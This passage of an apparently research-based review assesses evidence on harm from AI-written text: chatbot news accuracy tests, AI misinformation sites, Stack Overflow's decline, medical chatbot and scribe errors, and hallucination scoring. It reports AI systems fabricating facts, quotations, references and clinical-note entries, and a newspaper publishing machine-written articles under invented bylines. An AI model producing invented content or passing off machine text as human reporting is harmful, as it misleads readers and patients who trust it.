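The scandals also involved unusually prominent publications. AI text appeared in 9.3% of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and in 1.7% at larger ones. A small local paper has fewer readers who might notice a false statistic, and they often don't know that AI was involved. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, Russell and colleagues found that only seven authors had disclosed using AI. One paper, the Argonaut, appeared to consist entirely of machine-written articles published under the names of invented reporters.

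Exposure is almost certainly rising. In the opinion pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the share of pieces flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Whether errors per article have fallen is unknown. The 41% from 2025 is modestly lower than CNET's 53%, but CNET counted trivial corrections and the two sets of articles covered different subjects. Mengesha and colleagues would call this trend Unclassifiable. Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned that people would take machine text as meaningful, and that clearly happened here among people whose job is to check facts.

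### How chatbots answer questions about the news

Readers increasingly ask chatbots about the news. In the Reuters Institute's annual survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from 2025, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). A survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, found that one in five Britons use AI to access news, according to Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

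The BBC ran the first large test in December 2024. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current stories and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject graded the answers, according to Owen (2025). They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reported that 13% of the quotations the chatbots attributed to BBC articles were altered or absent from the article.

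The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, then extended the test to 22 organisations in 18 countries. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of the same four chatbots gave in May and June 2025. The journalists did not know which chatbot had written each answer. They counted a factual error as significant if it could materially mislead a reader, and applied a similar standard to sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion. By these standards, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue.

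Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, so the 45% is not the share of false answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, which includes answers that cited no source or linked to a page that did not support the claim. Gemini accounted for much of this, with sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. Accuracy problems were about equally common in all four, at 18% to 22%.

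Some of the errors were basic. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in response to at least one broadcaster, weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may also have produced sourcing failures that an ordinary user would not see. But the questions came from real searches and were not designed to trip up the chatbots. The organisers also had to choose them well in advance, so few concerned breaking news, which is hardest for chatbots. So it is not obvious that the test exaggerated the problem.

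The BBC's results give the only direct comparison over time. The share of its answers with significant issues fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. There was a clearer fall in the share of answers that confused opinion with fact, from 12% to 3%. EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

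### Fewer refusals, more false answers

In the second round, the chatbots refused to answer 0.5% of all questions (including local ones that broadcasters had added), down from 3% in the BBC's first test. A model that answers everything will give more correct answers and more false ones. NewsGuard's regular tests show how large this effect can be.

NewsGuard takes ten false claims circulating online and puts each to about ten chatbots as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. Its analysts record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or declined to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives the shares of false answers and refusals for two years. The remaining answers debunked the claims.

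| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The title is accurate, but correct answers also became more common. As refusals disappeared, the share of false answers rose by 17 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 14. Among the questions that chatbots answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, which is far from double. NewsGuard blames web search, which allowed the chatbots to discuss recent events but also led them to propaganda sites that they could not distinguish from credible ones. Whether users are worse off depends partly on what they did after a refusal, since refusals were useful to anyone who then turned to a reliable newspaper.

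Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, found false claims in 28% of 330 answers in June 2025. NewsGuard again reported just over 28% in its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), so the rate did not climb steadily after August 2025. Each round tests only ten claims, and a few hard ones can move the result by several points. One prompt in three is also written as if by a propagandist, who would not be overtrusting the AI.

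Gordon Crovitz of NewsGuard predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024, and for news claims he was probably right. In the company's 2023 tests, chatbots repeated at least 80% of false news claims. In August 2024, the share would have been only 49% even if every refusal had been a false answer, though the tests in the two years did not use identical prompts. False answers rose a year later, which suggests that some of the improvement came from chatbots declining to answer.

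### Why the tests disagree

Results from 2026 range from very good to very poor, mainly because researchers asked different kinds of question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in February with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%. Accuracy fell by 16% to 17% when the models had to write the answer themselves. It also varied by language, averaging 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other five regional services. The models read Hindi well, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page with different figures. Two of the researchers summarise the study's results in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026).

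Accuracy dropped most when the researchers put a false detail in the question. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% on the American and Canadian questions then scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Detecting the false detail did not ensure a correct answer, since Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. This weakness matters outside the laboratory because people often misremember a name or repeat a rumour when they ask about the news. However, nobody has measured how many real questions contain such a mistake, so neither set of scores shows how accurate the models are in everyday use.

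Chatbots also often failed to identify news sources in a 2025 test. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each of eight chatbots 200 excerpts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. ChatGPT's search tool answered every query and was completely wrong on 57%, while Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). The Next Web adds that these numbers have not improved, but its evidence is a different test, run by Forum AI. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also gives a 90% failure rate on elections, but that figure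 combines accuracy with bias and choice of sources, and graders can reasonably disagree about the last two.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. Several models treated an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window as real. Full Fact did not publish the number of questions it asked, so an error rate cannot be calculated. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a developer channel, and that the Gemini website debunked the same claims when the company retested them. By then Full Fact had published its own articles on the claims, which some of the models later cited, so Google's retest was easier than the original test.

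None of these results compare AI answers with what people would otherwise have read. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) makes that comparison. The American broadcaster and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026. On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories. They also failed to challenge a story less often than the first page of search results, which counted as failing when every relevant link repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than the links below them, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story more than half the time.

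For someone deciding between a chatbot and a search engine, this is evidence that the chatbot reduces the risk. But a confident paragraph may affect a reader differently than a page of links. When asked about a false report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and gave no caution until the sixth paragraph. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. Google is right that the failure rate can't describe everyday searches, but the comparison between tools is still useful.

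| Test | Sample | Who graded | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC, December 2024 | 362 answers, 4 chatbots | BBC journalists | A significant issue of any kind | 51% |
| EBU, May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers, 4 chatbots | 271 journalists | A significant issue of any kind | 45% (20% for accuracy) |
| Columbia, March 2025 | 200 excerpts for each of 8 chatbots | Researchers | Wrong headline, publisher, date or link | 57% completely wrong for ChatGPT |
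| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 11 chatbots | NewsGuard analysts | Repeating the claim | Just over 28% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | 12,600 answers, 6 models | Answer key | Wrong choice | 4% to 7% for the best three |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions, 6 chatbots | NPR journalists | Not clearly debunking the story | About a quarter |

These tests are relevant to the forecasts that models would make fewer errors. Whether the best models of early 2026 met Suleyman's threshold of 20%, as Marcus reported it, depended on the type of question. They met it easily on multiple-choice questions about the news but missed it on questions with a false premise.

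The evidence of overtrust among readers comes mostly from surveys. In BBC research that EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. The journalists in the European test found that checking one answer thoroughly could take several hours, and few readers would spend that long. About half of American adults who get news from chatbots told pollsters they had come across information they believed was inaccurate. Many readers therefore do not believe every answer. These findings do not show how often someone believed a false answer and acted on it.

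### The tidal wave of misinformation

Marcus's warning of a tidal wave was mainly about supply, which did grow. NewsGuard counted 49 websites publishing mostly unreliable AI-written news in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. NPR reported that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used generative AI to publish more articles. But a count of websites doesn't measure how many people read them, and many of these sites exist to collect advertising money from accidental visitors.

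The 2024 elections were the first big test of whether the material reached people. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners identified on its platforms around that year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes that WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 viral pieces of AI content across the British, French and European elections, and found no sign that this content had changed a result.

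These findings support Simon, Altay and Mercier's 2023 argument that demand, not supply, limits the reach of false stories. However, Meta's 1% is probably an underestimate, because a fact-checker can often recognise a fake photograph, but an article written by a model looks like any other article. The elections also took place before several further generations of image and video tools, so the findings don't show what happened in later campaigns.

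Marcus could draw a deeper reply from his original essay. He described the "firehose of propaganda", a Russian strategy that aims to make people unsure what to believe. On this view, studies of whether voters believed a particular fake measure the wrong thing, because the damage would appear as a general loss of trust. Trust in news did fall to 37% in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, its lowest since measurement began in 2015. But the same survey found that trust in most individual news brands was holding up, and it links the decline to several causes, including audiences' dislike of how publishers cover long-running stories. AI-generated falsehoods could contribute to that pattern, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the other causes.

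Chatbots can spread false stories in a way that the 2023 argument did not address. If a chatbot's search finds a propaganda site with almost no readers, the site can still influence the answer given to someone who may have wanted the truth. NewsGuard believes that Russian operations plant false stories online for this purpose. NPR found that AI answers cited state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did, so chatbots do expose people to these sites, but no more than search engines already did.

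Marcus's prediction was partly right, since propagandists and advertising farms adopted the tools much as he expected. He set no threshold for his stronger claim, that society would be "overrun", and the best evidence from 2024 points against it. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right about that year's elections as far as anyone could measure. Marcus's testimony that democracy was under threat can't be scored, because a threat can exist without being carried out. None of these counts include fraud with cloned voices and faces, which is a separate harm.

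### Why Stack Overflow declined

Stack Overflow shrank even more than Marcus feared. Its users posted more than 100,000 new questions a month in late 2022 and fewer than 10,000 a month by the end of 2025. The site did not close, and monthly questions had been declining for years before ChatGPT, but they fell much faster after its release.

Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs investigated the cause in a 2024 paper in *PNAS Nexus*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the model was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to these sites. The drop was larger for the most popular programming languages, where a model trained on public code should perform best.

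Programmers left the site mainly because they found it easier to ask ChatGPT themselves, which means that many of them considered its answers good enough to use. If bad answers had driven them away, the quality of posts should have fallen first. The researchers found no significant change in quality as measured by users' votes, and experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts. Marcus's forecast that worthless answers would kill the site is therefore not borne out. However, votes are an imperfect measure, because users may approve a plausible wrong answer, and the site's ban on ChatGPT answers may have prevented the flood he described.

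## Safety reports and case reports from medicine

Hospitals and regulators were collecting reports of harm to patients long before chatbots, but they designed their reporting systems for drugs, implants and mistakes by staff. Harm to someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice at home may not fit any of these systems. An invented line in a clinical note can stay in a patient's file for years without anyone noticing that it is false. The public record contains very few confirmed injuries from AI-written text, either because doctors and patients catch most of the errors or because almost nobody traces injuries back to them.

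### How an injury would enter the record

| Route | What prompts a report | Why it may miss a chatbot's wrong answer | Why it may miss an invented line in a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device reports | A death, injury or malfunction linked to a medical device | General chatbots are not regulated devices | Record-keeping software is usually exempt in the United States |
| Hospital incident systems | Staff notice a mistake and report it | The patient acted at home | The line looks like something a colleague wrote |
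| Published case reports | Doctors find a case unusual enough to write up | The patient must mention the chatbot | The mistake looks like ordinary bad record-keeping |
| Malpractice claims | An injured patient finds someone to sue | No doctor gave the advice | The claim targets the doctor who signed the note |
| Coroners | A sudden or unexplained death | The coroner would need the chat history | The coroner would need a recording of the visit |

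The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers and hospitals to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that used generative AI, the kind that writes text. The law also exempts software that keeps patient records and some software that advises doctors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most chatbots and note-taking tools therefore fall outside the main US system for counting device failures.

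Hospital reporting systems cover more kinds of mistake but miss most of them. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that they captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists reasons harm from devices goes unreported: staff don't realise that a device was involved, don't know how to report it, or work where people seldom report anything.

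Suppose a note-taking tool adds "no masses found" to the note for a visit where nobody checked for masses. The doctor signs the note without noticing the error. A year later, a second doctor reads it and decides against a scan. By the time someone finds a tumour, the file shows a normal examination, and the recording of the visit may no longer exist. A lawyer or coroner would probably conclude that the first doctor had missed a mass.

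People responsible for safety often can't tell whether AI has made a mistake. ECRI, a nonprofit patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people in 2026, mostly managers in charge of quality, safety or risk. In the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 9% is not an error rate, because one manager may answer for thousands of patients and the survey covered many kinds of AI. But it suggests that errors reach patients more often than the few published cases would suggest.

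### What the device reports contain

The largest public counts come from device reports, though these mostly concern software that analyses scans, heart signals or laboratory samples. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed with the FDA between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter with an app.

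About 91% of the 943 reports described malfunctions. Two listed a death, but the caller did not connect the death to the device in either case. None of the reports gave the location of the event, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional. The FDA's three categories (malfunction, injury and death) suit a broken part better than a program that runs as designed but performs badly for some patients.

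Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the same database for 691 devices and found 489 events, including 30 injuries and one death. That is about half as many events as Babic and colleagues found, even though Lin, Jain and colleagues searched in November 2024, after the period the other team covered. The two teams selected devices and matched them to reports in different ways, and because the count depends so heavily on matching, it is weak evidence of a trend.

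An absence of reports is also weak evidence of safety. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 826 had no report in the FDA database or in safety notices from 18 European countries. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the sample. A recall need not involve an injury, and the researchers probably missed some reports because they matched them to devices by name.

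The most alarming allegations concern TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Before its maker added AI, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, according to the version of Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* published by Tuoi Tre News. Two people who had strokes are suing, but Reuters could not verify their claims. TruDi's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

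If those claims are true, the software misled surgeons about where their instruments were. That would be a serious failure of medical AI, and perhaps a case of overtrust, but it would not involve fluent false text. Counting it as a hallucination would make the warnings about language models look better supported than they are.

### Patients who acted on AI advice

The best-documented physical injury after chatbot advice is the bromide poisoning described in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Too much bromide can cause psychosis. After three months, his bromide level was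 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold, and he recovered during a three-week stay.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have read a true statement and applied it to food. If so, ChatGPT didn't hallucinate, but the episode would still fit the warning by Weidinger and colleagues that a true answer can mislead when it omits something critical.

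The man had studied nutrition at college and wanted to experiment on himself, which also contributed. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Those terms may matter for liability, but people still ask chatbots about their health.

The doctors found the cause partly because large amounts of bromide distort a standard blood test for chloride, and poison specialists recognised the unusual pattern. The man had at first said he was taking no medicines or supplements, and he explained the experiment only as he improved. If he had instead stopped taking heart tablets on a chatbot's advice and then had a heart attack, his doctors would have seen an ordinary heart attack. Published cases will therefore overrepresent strange poisonings and miss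 common illnesses that bad advice made worse.

Some patients receive AI advice without choosing to consult a chatbot. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI search summaries had given misleading health information. One included advice for people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said could leave them too weak for treatment. Others listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without the context needed to interpret them. Google removed some of the liver summaries after the story appeared. The Guardian showed that dangerous advice had reached a very large audience, but it did not establish that anyone had been harmed by following it.

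The deaths that families have publicly tied to chatbots mostly involve suicide or delusions, which raise different questions from a wrong medical fact.

### Errors in clinical notes

Doctors mostly encounter AI-written text through scribes, programs that record a consultation and draft the note. Scribes were the most commonly encountered AI tools in ECRI's survey, at 37%. The most detailed public audit of scribes is the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). It examined how Supply Ontario, an agency of the Canadian province's government, chose the 20 suppliers it had approved to sell scribes to doctors.

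Supply Ontario had given every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals had then assessed the notes. All 20 approved systems made mistakes:

| Error | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information, including additions to the treatment plan | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one visit | 17 |
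| Missed some or all of those details in both visits | 6 |

Some systems invented referrals for therapy or orders for blood tests. One of the false statements was that the doctor had found no masses.

Errors were widespread across products, but two recordings are too few to estimate how often a scribe errs in practice. A single unfamiliar drug name could account for all 12 wrong drugs. On the other hand, suppliers produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times before choosing what to submit. They had to attest that the notes were unedited, but nobody watched them produce them. The systems may therefore have performed worse than their scores suggest.

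Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a system could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

The minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors had come up in testing and that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). Doctors also objected that the tests dated from 2024 and left out the review that doctors are supposed to give each note. Both points are fair, and the audit did not identify a patient whom a false note had injured. But the defence relies on doctors catching the errors. The software didn't require them to confirm that they had read a note, and confirming it would not prove that they had read it carefully. Missing details are probably the hardest errors to catch, because the doctor has to remember what the patient said instead of spotting something odd on the page.

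*Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, refers to errors in testing and "some actual use", but the auditor's error figures all come from simulated visits. An incident database can therefore include failed tests as well as hospital admissions, so its total is a poor measure of injuries.

Transcription software can also invent words before a language model summarises the transcript. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Long pauses made inventions more likely,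 so people who speak haltingly face a greater risk.

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical tool the company Nabla had built on Whisper, and that the tool had transcribed about seven million visits. Nabla deleted the original recordings, citing data safety, so a doctor who later doubted a note could not check it against what the patient had said.

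The 1% figure doesn't apply directly to those seven million visits, because Nabla had adapted the model and the study used short clips. The figure is also out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper in December 2023, many of the inventions had disappeared, and OpenAI released more accurate speech models in 2025. Measuring the current rate would require comparing recordings and notes from real consultations, which is impossible if the company has deleted the audio.

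A 2025 case from London shows how an AI error can stay in a medical record even after staff notice it. Fortune reported that a patient was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. He had seen a doctor about tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his records listed diabetes and suspected heart disease, along with a hospital at an obviously fictional address in "Health City". A health service representative said a staff member had noticed and corrected the error but then saved the wrong version.

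That employee had caught the AI's mistake, so the safeguard failed because of an ordinary slip, not overtrust. The harm was small, and the patient found out because the false diagnosis led to an invitation letter he could recognise as wrong. An invented allergy or a missing symptom might not have prompted a letter.

The tool was registered with the British regulator as a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk class. In April 2025, NHS England had told hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes that had at least this registration. Companies register most Class I products on their own declaration, without an independent assessment.

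### ECRI's rankings

The most often cited ranking on this subject comes from ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, which placed chatbot misuse above system outages and substandard medical products for 2026. The year before, ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranked AI-enabled health technology in general first.

To rank hazards, ECRI draws on member surveys, published research, laboratory tests and incident investigations (Blum, 2026, *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*). Its experts then judge which hazards most need attention. They can reasonably rank a hazard first because it is new and spreading quickly, even if few people have been hurt so far, so neither ranking means that AI injured more patients than anything else on the list. The two lists also don't show a trend, because the top entry changed from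 AI in health technology to the misuse of chatbots.

ECRI found real errors. In one test, a chatbot approved an electrode placement that would have put the patient at risk of burns, as Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard* describes. But ECRI deliberately tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, not products built for health such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking is therefore a warning about tools that patients and doctors use informally, and provides little evidence about specialist products.

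A separate ECRI list, in *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*, covers all kinds of threats to patient safety. For 2026, ECRI ranked AI use in diagnosis first and the failure to recognise and report harm fifth. ECRI has collected safety reports for decades, so its doubts about how complete such reports are deserve some weight.

### Benefits that trials have measured

The strongest evidence that medical AI helps patients comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers randomly assigned each woman's scan to radiologists supported by AI or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (*The Lancet*, 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false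 alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The trial could measure harm as well as benefit. If the AI led radiologists to miss a cancer, the cancer would often show up before the next screening, and the researchers would count it. They also knew how many women they had screened, so they could calculate a rate. For chatbots, the public record provides neither a count of harms like this nor the total needed to calculate a rate. Few other AI devices have been tested this way. Lin and colleagues found data from randomised trials for only six of the 691 devices they reviewed, and data on patient outcomes for three.

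Success at reading scans doesn't carry over to chatbots, because the tasks differ. The screening software answers one question about one kind of image, and a radiologist sees the same image. A chatbot answers any question, often from someone who leaves out an important symptom, and it can invent a drug dose or a supporting study that the user may have no way to check.

Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 American doctors to their usual way of working or to one of two AI scribes, which draft notes for doctors to review. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild adverse event in two months. This is some evidence that serious harm from scribes is uncommon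 when doctors review the notes, but two months is too short for most consequences of a false entry to appear.

Language models may also prevent errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool that reviewed their decisions and flagged possible mistakes. Those clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. Patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, took part in the study. The clinicians were trained and made their own decisions first, which is safer than a patient asking a chatbot alone at home.

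Researchers have measured benefits from some of the tools clinicians use and have measured little injury. There are no reliable totals for how often general chatbots help or harm the patients who consult them. Chatbots probably send some people to hospital in time and keep others away, but doctors are unlikely to publish case reports about patients who received good advice.

### Few injuries or poor detection

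A handful of published case reports could reflect a few serious injuries or thousands. OpenAI estimated in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. If one in a million of those users were seriously injured as a result each day, there would be about 14,600 injuries a year. If one in 5,000 of those injuries led to a published case report, about three reports would appear. Three would also appear if there were only three injuries and doctors published every one. Both sets of assumptions are invented for illustration.

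If chatbot advice had led thousands of people to poison themselves with unusual chemicals, poison centres and emergency departments would probably have noticed, because such poisonings are rare and leave traces. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that this kind of harm has not been widespread. The same argument doesn't work for delayed treatment, missed drug interactions or errors in medical notes. These happen every day without AI, so a modest increase would go unnoticed.

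Under the framework of Mengesha and colleagues, AI text in medicine is therefore Unclassifiable. Exposure is rising among patients and clinicians, but nobody can tell whether harm per use is rising or falling. A rise in reports over the next few years would not settle this, because the reporting systems are changing. ECRI has added a channel for AI errors to its reporting network. It also plans to work with the FDA on tracking how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Both projects should find errors that previously would not have been recorded.

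The FDA (2026) has also asked for advice on regulating generative AI devices, including how to monitor them once they are in use. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety because they are best placed to evaluate their own products, as *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports. Although developers can test a model before selling it, only the clinic can see whether a tired doctor corrected a particular note. Device rules would also not cover general chatbots unless the FDA began to treat them as devices.

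Two fairly simple studies would reveal more than another year of voluntary reports. Hospitals could keep the audio from a random sample of consultations, with the patients' consent, and have independent doctors compare it with the signed notes. That would measure the errors that remain after review, which the Ontario tests could not. For a few weeks, emergency departments could also ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot and what they did as a result. The survey would include people whom a chatbot had rightly sent to hospital, so it would record benefits as well as harm. It would still miss anyone who stayed at home because a chatbot had reassured them.

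If the bromide patient's account is accurate, the case confirms the warning by Weidinger and colleagues about bad medical information. It also supports Marcus's 2023 prediction about incompetent advice from chatbots, at least for physical health. It is a counterexample to Yann LeCun's remark that nobody could show any victims of language models, though it involves only one patient and the chat log is missing. This record cannot confirm or refute the stronger warning that overtrust in AI text would injure patients on a large scale, because the reporting systems would probably have missed most such injuries.

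## Experiments on how often models err and whether people notice

Unlike hospitals, researchers running an experiment can calculate an error rate, because they choose the questions, know the correct answers and record every response. Harm from overtrust depends on how often models are wrong and how often people accept the errors. Researchers have measured both, but rarely in the same experiment.

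### Scoring a wrong answer and a refusal

OpenAI's researchers objected to benchmarks that report only accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, because they score a wrong answer the same as "I don't know."

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore reports two other scores for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including refusals and partly right answers. The net score is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A refusal leaves the net score unchanged, and a guess raises the expected net score only if it is more likely than not to be right.

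A model can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other because the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model gets right. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test, 90 correctly and ten wrongly. Its hallucination rate is 100% and its net score is 80. A more cautious model declines 81 questions, gets ten right and gets nine wrong. Its hallucination rate is 10%, but its net score is 1 and almost half of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with a low hallucination rate usually declines when it does not know the answer, but the answers it does give may still often be wrong.

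The table applies these definitions to four real models. The OpenAI rows use the company's published figures for its own set of short questions. For the other two models, Artificial Analysis gives the net score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate. The remaining figures are calculated from these, with some rounding.

| Model | Question set | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
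|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | −4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Artificial Analysis | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Artificial Analysis | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Someone who tends to believe whatever they read would therefore be safer with Gemini, though someone who checks everything might prefer Claude.

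### Error rates from 2023 to late 2026

Early tests mostly asked models for references. In 2023 Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then checked all 636 references by hand. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely fabricated. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that in 2024 Chelli and colleagues found that 28.6% of GPT-4's references and 91.4% of Google Bard's in medical reviews were hallucinated.

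A model's error rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-3.5 invented more than half of its references in Walters and Wilder's test but about a quarter of its court citations in Liu and colleagues' test, so a trend in error rates is meaningful only within a single test.

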